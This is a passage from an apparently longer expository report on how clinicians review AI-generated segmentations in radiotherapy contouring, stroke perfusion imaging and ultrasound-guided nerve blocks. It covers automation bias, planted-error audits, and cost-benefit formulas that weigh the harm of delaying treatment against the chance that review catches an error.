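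The radiographers edited 13 of 14 structures less in routine work than staff had when the centre first evaluated the software. Only one of the four radiographers still corrected the brain as much as in the evaluation. The researchers presented these findings to the radiographers in July 2024. Over the next ten days, one radiographer's average score fell from 0.95 to 0.66, which meant this person was now changing a large part of the outlines.

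Doolan and colleagues read the drop as a sign of less automation bias. It does show that feedback can change behaviour, but the audit has no independent reference contour, so it can't show that the new edits were improvements. A radiographer who has just learned that colleagues think they edit too little may start moving lines that were fine. The earlier decline could also mean either that staff stopped looking carefully or that they learned which corrections don't matter. To separate these explanations, an expert could outline a sample of the same scans without seeing the original or edited contours. If the edits bring contours closer to the expert's, they are real corrections.

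Planted errors directly test whether a reviewer would catch a mistake, and the Royal College of Radiologists lists them as a way to measure bias. The department should plant them in copies of old cases so that none can reach a patient. The set must include correct contours as well, or a reviewer who flags nearly everything, like the third physicist in Houston, will get a perfect score.

A test will overstate how much routine review catches if it reveals to reviewers which error is being tested. One of the Houston physicists who had ignored margins began to flag them after the subject came up. Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Catching 40 of 50 narrows that range to about 66% to 90%.

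Forghani and colleagues use real incidents in a similar way, for training. They rebuilt three of their 41 cases, including the one with the target outside its ring, in a simulator that works like the treatment console. Staff can practise finding each error and see how it affects the dose. The researchers haven't yet evaluated whether this makes teams better at catching errors. They also suggest setting a limit of half the prescribed dose outside the ring, which would expose a target drawn in the wrong place without relying on someone to spot it by eye.

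A checklist documents that someone went through the steps of a review, and the Royal College of Radiologists says that checklists also reduce automation bias. A reviewer can tick "margin checked" without measuring anything, so a checklist is better evidence if it requires specific findings, such as the margin in millimetres or the lowest slice that contains bladder. The reviewer then has to find the answer, and a colleague can verify it later.

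Peer review adds the judgment of colleagues who didn't sign off on the contour. The College encourages departments to discuss all accepted automatic contours at peer review meetings, and to review cases where the software did badly so that staff learn where it tends to fail. When treatment is planned days ahead, colleagues can still correct the contour in time. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the meeting takes place after the session, so it can protect only the remaining sessions, and after a thrombectomy decision it can help only future patients. Colleagues at the meeting also see a contour that someone has already approved, which may influence them as the software's version influenced the first reviewer. Their check would be more independent if they saw the scan without the contour first.

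## Acting now or waiting for review

While a patient is still on the table or in the scanner, the team has to decide whether a check is worth the minutes it takes. Waiting is worth it when

p × r × H > D

Here p is the probability that the output contains an error that would change the treatment, r is the share of these errors that review corrects, H is the harm that a correction prevents, and D is the harm of the delay. Every patient who waits bears D, although a patient benefits only when review corrects such an error.

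Suppose H is 20 and D is 1, in arbitrary units. If review repairs 90% of errors, waiting is better when the chance of an error is above 1 ÷ (0.9 × 20), or about 6%. If review repairs only 30%, the threshold is 1 ÷ (0.3 × 20), or about 17%. As in Chow's rule, a weaker reviewer raises the threshold. Reviewers also spoil some good outputs. If they introduce a serious error into 1% of them, the thresholds rise to about 7% and 19%.

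### Why a correction in millimetres isn't a repair rate

In Essen, the average physician removed 30% of the contour error. This does not mean that r is 0.3, because the 30% is a share of a distance, whereas r is the share of errors that stop mattering after review. Suppose a contour is 7 mm off and the correction leaves 4.9 mm. If the margin can absorb 5 mm, the remaining error no longer matters because the tumour gets its full dose, but if the margin can absorb only 3 mm, part of the tumour is still underdosed.

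Studies that calculate the dose come closer to measuring r. With a 3 mm margin, the number of underdosed slivers in Essen fell from 5 to 3 after correction, a repair rate of 40%. In the bladder study by Åström and colleagues, the share of inadequate plans fell from 4 in 10 to 2 in 70, a repair rate of 93%. Both rates are rough because they start from only five slivers and four inadequate plans, and the Essen figure describes the merged contour of 13 physicians.

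Nobody seems to have measured a repair rate for perfusion maps. Radiologists accept or reject the infarct core volume rather than redraw the core's edge, so the figure needed is how often they reject a wrong volume when time is short.

### What a minute costs before clot removal

*Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* gives the often-repeated estimate that a typical patient with a blocked large artery loses 1.9 million neurons for every minute without blood flow. Knowing how the patient's chances change is more useful for weighing a delay against an error.

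The HERMES analysis pooled individual records from five thrombectomy trials. Among 390 patients in whom doctors had substantially restored blood flow, each hour of delay lowered the odds of a better outcome by 16%, according to *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions*. Qiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy*, found a smaller effect in 288 patients at one hospital in Xingtai, China, where the odds of living independently fell by 8% per hour. A Danish study, *Reducing delay to endovascular reperfusion after relocating a thrombolysis unit*, measured the time from the scan to restored blood flow, which is the interval a review would lengthen. The odds of a better outcome fell by 5% for every 10 minutes, or about 26% per hour.

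The table applies these rates to a patient with a 45% chance of living independently if treated at once, the rate among treated patients in DEFUSE 3. The results are approximate because the HERMES and Danish odds cover the whole disability scale, not just independence.

| Delay | HERMES rate | Xingtai rate | Danish rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 44.6% | 44.8% | 44.4% |
| 20 minutes | 43.6% | 44.3% | 42.5% |
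| 60 minutes | 40.7% | 42.9% | 37.6% |

The Danish rate probably overstates the harm of pausing for review. It is based on an interval that includes the procedure, and a clot that is hard to remove both lengthens the procedure and worsens the outcome. Unadjusted comparisons overstate the harm even more. In Xingtai, 45.7% of patients treated within 4.5 hours became independent, compared with 16.2% of those treated after 6 hours. When Qiao and colleagues adjusted for age, stroke severity and other differences, late treatment lowered the odds of independence by only 25%.

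Economic models measure the same loss in healthy time. *Quantified health and cost effects of faster endovascular treatment*, which uses Dutch registry data, estimates that each minute saved adds 1.4 disability-free days. *Quality of life and cost consequence of delays in endovascular treatment*, a Chinese model, puts the loss at 165 healthy days per hour of delay. At these rates, the average treated patient would lose between one and two weeks of healthy life to a five-minute review. This loss matters, but it is small compared with losing the benefit of thrombectomy.

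A hospital is unlikely to detect the effect of saving a few minutes in its own patient outcomes. After western Sweden introduced its current stroke software, the adjusted median time from plain CT to groin puncture fell from 47 to 35 minutes, but Karlsson and colleagues found no significant change in clinical outcomes. At the HERMES or Danish rate, saving 12 minutes would raise the share of independent patients by only about 1 to 1.5 percentage points, which is too small to detect reliably among 970 patients.

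These are averages, and some patients lose brain tissue much faster than others. RAPID reports an index of this, the share of the underperfused region (Tmax above 6 seconds) where Tmax is also above 10 seconds. Buoso and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that other vessels are supplying little blood and that the core may grow quickly. The index was 0 for the 81-year-old woman with a core of 3 ml, who could probably have waited a short time. It was 0.6 for the 85-year-old woman whose scan carried the yellow warning. Her output needed checking more than most, but a delay was probably also riskier for her. Her index came from the same doubtful scan, so it may be wrong too.

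### A target that moves during the review

In online adaptive radiotherapy, the target can move away from the contour the team has just approved if treatment is delayed. Most of the evidence comes from pairs of scans, one taken at the start of the session and one just before the beam is turned on.

In *Adaptation Time as a Determinant of the Dosimetric Effectiveness*, Khouya, Pöttgen and colleagues (2023) studied nine patients in Essen who were having part of the bladder treated. They used a 5 mm margin and a measure of effective dose that gives most weight to the parts of the target receiving the lowest dose. Based on the anatomy at the start of each session, the effective dose was at least 95% of the prescription in all 137 sessions. By the second scan, after a median of 18.8 minutes, it had fallen below 95% in 34% of sessions. The researchers estimated that, if the bladder filled steadily,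 only 2% of sessions would have been below 95% at 10 minutes. The margin had to grow by about 1.9 mm to make up for a further five minutes.

The average hides differences between patients. Delay clearly mattered for five of the nine, who tended to start with smaller bladders, and much less for the other four. Three of those four had a balloon in the rectum, which may have held the target steadier. Khouya and colleagues could not precisely predict the movement in one session from another, so a physician can't reliably tell from Monday's scans how much time there will be on Tuesday.

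Delay matters less in prostate treatment. Yoganathan, Basith and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating intra‐fraction motion and its dosimetric impact in ethos online adaptive radiotherapy*, compared scans taken 13 minutes apart in 52 sessions. The prostate's contour had shifted by an average of about 3.8 mm in each direction, but with margins of 5 to 7 mm, the target's coverage didn't change significantly. Malygina, Auerbach and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-adaptational changes in online adaptive radiotherapy*, found that after roughly 15 to 20 minutes, the adapted plan still covered the prostate better than the original plan did. For most of the dose goals they checked, the delay made a passing plan fail in no more than 5% of sessions, usually because gas had moved through the bowel.

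A team can also slow the anatomical change. *Quantification and dosimetric impact of intra‐fractional bladder changes* (Valencia Lozano, Buss and colleagues, 2025) reports on 183 sessions for pelvic cancers. Bladders filled at 3.4 ml per minute in patients who had drunk water beforehand and 0.8 ml per minute in those who had emptied their bladders. At these rates, a five-minute wait adds 17 ml in the first group and 4 ml in the second. However, when only part of the bladder needs treatment, a full bladder keeps more of its wall away from the beam.

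The time available also depends on how efficiently the department works. Malygina, Palm and Hecht (2026) timed 1,366 prostate sessions at the clinic in Homburg, Germany, that calls its physicians by radio. Automating one contour that staff had drawn by hand cut the average time between the first scan and contour approval from 16.0 to 10.5 minutes. After a scanner upgrade, the average was 10.1 minutes, including any wait for the physician. The median visit took 23 minutes, and 93% of visits took no more than 30. Five more minutes would still fit into most half-hour slots, so the schedule is rarely a good reason to skip a check in a prostate session.

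### Options that don't need the mask

Acting on a doubtful mask and waiting for a reviewer aren't the only choices. A fallback is a way to proceed that doesn't depend on the mask. It has its own expected harm, F, because it is usually less precise than a good mask. The expected harms to compare are

- act now: p × H
- wait: D + p × (1 − r) × H
- fall back: F

With H at 20, D at 1 and F at 2, the best option changes as the chance of error rises.

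| Chance of error | Act now | Wait, 90% repaired | Wait, 30% repaired | Fall back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 12.0 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 2.0 |

At 20%, the team should wait for a good reviewer but fall back if the reviewer is weak. At 60%, the mask is so doubtful that falling back is better than waiting even for the good reviewer. An unreliable phone line has a similar effect to a weak reviewer. If the good reviewer answers only half the time, and the team otherwise waits in vain and then falls back, the expected harm at 20% is 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2, slightly more than the 2 from falling back at once.

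In stroke, the fallback is to decide from the plain CT and the artery scan, which the team already has by the time the perfusion map appears. Buoso and colleagues recommend always reading these two first. They note that recent trials and meta-analyses cast doubt on whether mandatory perfusion imaging adds anything to these scans early after onset, and that relying on perfusion alone may delay treatment or exclude suitable patients. They still consider perfusion imaging indispensable for patients who arrive late, though the 2026 American guideline is less strict.

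In radiotherapy, the fallback is the plan the team approved before the course began, but it may give the target too little dose. In *CBCT-based online adaptive radiotherapy of the bladder*, Fischer, Fischer and colleagues (2025) calculated the dose from the original and adapted plans for 160 sessions, both with a 5 mm margin. The physicians never chose the original plan. The median dose that at least 98% of the bladder would have received was 97.8% of the prescription with the adapted plan and 88.4% with the original. In a quarter of sessions, this dose was less than about 76% with the original plan.

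Those original plans performed badly largely because their margin assumed daily adaptation. Khouya and colleagues cite studies showing that bladder treatment without adaptation needs a margin of 15 to 25 mm. A department that wants a usable fallback therefore has to prepare in advance a second plan with a wide margin. The wider margin puts more healthy tissue in the beam. If the bladder is a sphere of 4 cm radius, a 5 mm margin brings the treated volume to about 380 ml and a 20 mm margin to about 900 ml. The larger volume would be hard to justify for all 20 sessions but may be acceptable for one.

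Prostate patients lose less with a non-adapted plan, though the loss depends on the measure. In a simulation on an MRI-guided machine, *Simulating an intra-fraction adaptive workflow to enable PTV margin reduction* found that without adaptation, the lowest dose anywhere in the prostate was under 95% of the prescription in 84% of sessions. A single underdosed spot is enough to bring the minimum below 95%, and on average 96.5% of the prostate still received the full dose.

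### A core near the cut-off, at night

A patient arrives at a small hospital ten hours after the onset of a stroke, and no neuroradiologist is on duty. The scan shows a blocked main artery. The software measures the core at 62 ml, and the hospital still applies the 70 ml limit. With a typical error of 15 ml, the chance that the true core is over the limit is 30%. Buoso and colleagues put the difference between software packages at up to 15 to 20 ml, so another package could easily have put this patient over the limit. A neuroradiologist elsewhere could look at the scan within 20 minutes.

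The harm from an error depends on its direction, so a 30% chance of error does not always justify review. The software's estimate of 62 ml favours treatment. If the true core is 80 ml, the patient has a thrombectomy that the hospital's limit would have ruled out. In the trials of patients with large cores, thrombectomy was still beneficial on average, so H is small. If H is 2 units instead of 20, even a reviewer who repairs 90% of errors prevents only 0.3 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.54 units of harm, less than the delay causes, so the team should go ahead. The case for going ahead is weaker for someone who is very old or was already disabled, because the trials included few such patients and a large core brings a higher risk of bleeding.

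If the software instead reports 78 ml, the chance that the true core is under the limit is again 30%, but this time the error would deny the patient an effective treatment. In DEFUSE 3, 45% of treated patients became independent, compared with 17% of the others, a difference of 28 percentage points. If the volume is right and the hospital keeps to its limit, the patient wasn't going to have a thrombectomy, so waiting does almost no harm. If the volume is wrong, the patient has the procedure 20 minutes later and still keeps at least 25 points of the benefit. So even a weak review is worth having before the team turns this patient away.

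At the same distance from the cut-off, a core volume below it justifies treating without review, while one above it justifies calling the neuroradiologist. A simple hospital rule would allow the core volume to be used to support a thrombectomy, but not to rule one out until a doctor has read the plain CT and the artery scan.

Review may add no delay if it runs alongside other steps. In western Sweden, the thrombectomy team comes in from home at night, and patients at smaller hospitals have to travel first. If staff at the smaller hospital alert the thrombectomy centre as soon as they see the blocked artery, the neuroradiologist can read the scan while the ambulance is on the road. If the first reading turns out to be wrong, the patient will have been transferred unnecessarily.

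The hospital should name a remote reader in advance, give them access to the source images, and limit how long the doctor on duty waits for an answer. It should decide who scores the plain CT if nobody answers, since ASPECTS varies between readers and the doctor on duty may rarely use it. It also needs to decide which patients, if any, the 70 ml limit still applies to, so that a tired doctor with a patient in the scanner doesn't have to work out whether large-core trials have made the hospital's protocol out of date.

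### A flagged target contour, with the patient on the table

Ten minutes into a bladder session, the software flags the target contour. The physician at the console is unsure about it, and a colleague who knows the patient could be there in five minutes.

An underdosed session can serve as the unit of harm for both the error and the delay. In the Essen patients, the share of sessions below 95% rose from 2% at 10 minutes to 34% at about 19, or roughly 3.6 percentage points per minute. Five more minutes therefore add a risk of about 18%. Waiting pays if

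p × r > 0.18

For waiting to be worthwhile, p has to be above 19% with the 93% repair rate from the study by Åström and colleagues, or above 45% with the 40% repair rate from Essen. In the lung study from the ESTRO congress, about 40% of the flagged contours were real errors. If the same were true here, waiting would be worthwhile only if the colleague were good at repairing such errors. Even this overstates the case for waiting, because not every real error leaves the target short of dose.

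The case for waiting is much clearer for a prostate patient, where a flag would usually justify the wait. If the whole adaptation makes about 5% of sessions miss a dose goal, waiting five minutes adds 1 to 2 percentage points. Waiting is then the better choice when the chance of a serious error is above roughly 4%, even at the lower repair rate.

These estimates assume that risk grows steadily with time, and they draw on small studies with different margins. They also treat the session in isolation, but an error that would recur in all 20 sessions justifies a longer review, especially in the first.

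The treatment is spread over many sessions, so the team can also use the wide-margin plan today and settle the contour in the evening, when no patient is waiting. Stroke teams can't postpone the decision. For the bladder patient with a weak reviewer, treating today and settling the contour later is probably the best choice. But the physician shouldn't compare the two plans by the doses shown on the console, because both doses depend on the doubtful contour.

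If the team does wait, it should take a second scan before turning on the beam and check where the target is now. Malygina, Auerbach and colleagues point out that Ethos can't adapt the plan again at this stage, and that it evaluates the dose on the second scan using contours from the first. The dose figures can therefore look fine even when the bladder has outgrown its contour, so someone has to check the image itself.

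Before a course of radiotherapy begins, the department should prepare the wide-margin plan, write down how the patient's target should look, and name who will come to review the segmentation if the software flags it. The time limit should start at the first scan rather than at the flag, because the anatomy starts to change as soon as the scan ends. The limit might be 15 minutes for a bladder patient and could be longer for a prostate patient.

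Calling for help only when needed can save time overall. Malygina, Palm and Hecht cite a bladder programme in which radiation therapists ran the sessions themselves and called a physician or physicist in 16% of them. Sessions were 3.5 minutes shorter on average.

### An overlay that nobody can review in time

When an anaesthetist is guiding a needle towards a nerve with a colour overlay on the ultrasound screen, the probe and the needle would move before a colleague could review a doubtful frame. A mistake could cause a punctured blood vessel, a collapsed lung or an injection into the nerve itself. *Current Status and Future Projections of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ultrasonography* (Tire, Mermer and colleagues, 2026) lists these complications for needles that are hard to see.

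Bowness, Burckett-St Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *Assistive artificial intelligence for ultrasound image interpretation in regional anaesthesia*, measured how often one such overlay is wrong. Experts recorded 720 scans of 40 healthy volunteers, covering nine kinds of nerve block. A commercial program, ScanNav, coloured the recordings, and three other experts judged each one. They reached a majority view on 1,624 structures, of which the program handled 93.5% correctly. It coloured the wrong place for 3.0% and missed a visible structure for 3.5%. The paper's abstract reverses the last two figures.

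| Nerve block | Structures | Wrong place | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fascia iliaca (groin) | 151 | 33 (21.9%) | 3 (2.0%) |
| Erector spinae (back) | 152 | 0 | 17 (11.2%) |
| Adductor canal (thigh) | 156 | 0 | 15 (9.6%) |
| Axillary (armpit) | 385 | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (2.1%) |
| Other five blocks | 780 | 14 (1.8%) | 14 (1.8%) |

More than two thirds of the misplaced colour came from a single nerve block. An anaesthetist who knows only the overall figure of 3% would trust the overlay far too much in the groin and perhaps too little in the armpit.

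The experts thought the overlay would raise the risk of nerve injury in 1.7% of the scans where it coloured nerves, and lower it in 63%. These opinions deserve some caution. For the groin block, the experts thought the overlay would make a failed block less likely in 97.5% of scans, even though the program misplaced a fifth of the structures, so either most of those errors were harmless or the experts rated the overlay too favourably. The recordings were also easier than clinical work, because each ended at the view the scanning expert considered best, and the volunteers had no known disease in the scanned area. At least one author is affiliated with Intelligent Ultrasound, which makes the program.

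Outside review can't help here, but the operator can stop the needle, turn off the colour overlay and look at the grey image. Suppose a pause of a few seconds does 0.01 units of harm, an uncaught error does 20, and the operator catches half of the errors by pausing. Pausing then reduces expected harm whenever the probability of an error is above 0.1%. The 1.7% from the expert ratings is well above that, so a brief look without colour is worthwhile every time the needle is about to pass a nerve, a vessel or the lining of the lung.

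How well a clinician can manage with the overlay turned off depends on their expertise. In *Evaluation of the impact of assistive artificial intelligence on ultrasound scanning*, 21 anaesthetists who were not experts in these blocks correctly identified 88.8% of structures with the overlay and 77.4% without it, so the share they got wrong roughly doubled when it was off. An expert who doubts the overlay can continue without it, but a beginner who doubts it should withdraw the needle and get help, or use another form of anaesthesia.

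Most of the review can happen before the needle goes in. The anaesthetist can first scan the area without the coloured overlay and name the structures, then turn the overlay on to check whether it matches. If it doesn't, a colleague still has time to come and look. The department should test the overlay separately for each type of block, then decide in advance which blocks it can be used for and who may use it without supervision. The control that hides the overlay also needs to be within reach of someone with a free hand.

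These error rates don't apply to overlays in keyhole surgery, where blood, smoke and stretched tissue cause different errors. But the surgeon can often hold the instruments still for a minute or two, which an anaesthetist with a needle beside a nerve would rather not do. Unless the patient is bleeding, a colleague can use that time to study a frozen frame before the surgeon cuts. The team should agree beforehand which steps always need this pause, such as cutting a duct or an artery. They should also agree that the surgeon will identify the anatomy without the overlay before cutting.
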